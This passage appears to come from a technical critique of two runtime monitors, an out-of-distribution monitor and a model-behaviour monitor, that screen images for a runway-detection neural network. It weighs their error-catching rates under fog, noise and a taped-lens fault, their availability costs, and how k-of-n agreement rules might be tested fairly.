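The model-behaviour monitor had different weaknesses. It remained useful in strong fog, where the network was wrong on 47 percent of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 29 percent overall. With moderate noise, the network was wrong on 60 percent of images, but errors made up only 20 percent of the monitor's rejections, and the monitor caught one error in 16.

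Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor is closely tied to the network, so the corruption disturbs both. Another, simpler reason may be that noise hides the runway completely and the network detects nothing. The monitor checks the values behind each detection, so it would then have little to check.

These failures are a good reason to use both kinds of monitor and let either one reject an image. The OOD monitor rejected every image with moderate noise, where the model-behaviour monitor was nearly useless. Requiring both to agree would have reduced the safety gain on these images from 0.600 to 0.037.

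Dario and colleagues accept the high availability cost on corrupted images because such images are rare. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the availability cost on uncorrupted images. If 1 percent of images had mild noise and the rest were uncorrupted, the OOD monitor's availability cost would be 0.155, and about 96 percent of it would come from the uncorrupted images.

### Testing an agreement rule on the same images

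The OOD monitor's high rejection rate on ordinary images might be a reason to try a 2-of-4 or all-channel version, but Dario and colleagues tested neither. At the same cut-offs, both would reduce availability less simply because they would reject fewer images. A fair test would therefore first adjust the cut-offs until every version rejects the same share of uncorrupted images, preferably far less than 19.1 percent.

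An agreement rule would then have to catch more corrupted images than the any-channel rule does. Fog is a promising case, because it can lower saturation, entropy and edge content together. Moderate frosted blur is another, because the any-channel rule has no measurable power to detect it. If several channels shift slightly without crossing their strict cut-offs, looser cut-offs combined with a vote could detect the change.

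The hardest case would be a fault that only one channel can detect. Torens and colleagues produced one by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the drone's camera lens for the last of their 12 flights. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same as on flights within the intended conditions, but edge content fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 without the tape.

An any-channel rule with a cut-off between those values would reject every taped image. A 2-of-4 or all-channel rule would reject one only if unaffected channels also raised alarms by chance. The test covered a single flight with one artificial fault, but a blurred lens is an ordinary camera problem. Any agreement rule for these four channels should have to pass this test.

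Even if the rule catches corruption, its rejections of ordinary images would be justified only if errors made up clearly more than 17.6 percent of the images it rejects after the other two monitors have accepted them. Publishing each channel's alarms for each image would let others calculate this percentage for every k-of-n rule without rerunning the network.

The test should also report results by runway, because availability measured over single images does not show how the rejections are distributed. If the OOD monitor rejects images because of the colour of the surrounding land, its rejections may fall mostly on a few airports, where the system would be unavailable for the whole approach. If the rejections are spread evenly, every approach loses some frames, but a system that can wait for the next good frame may hardly be affected.
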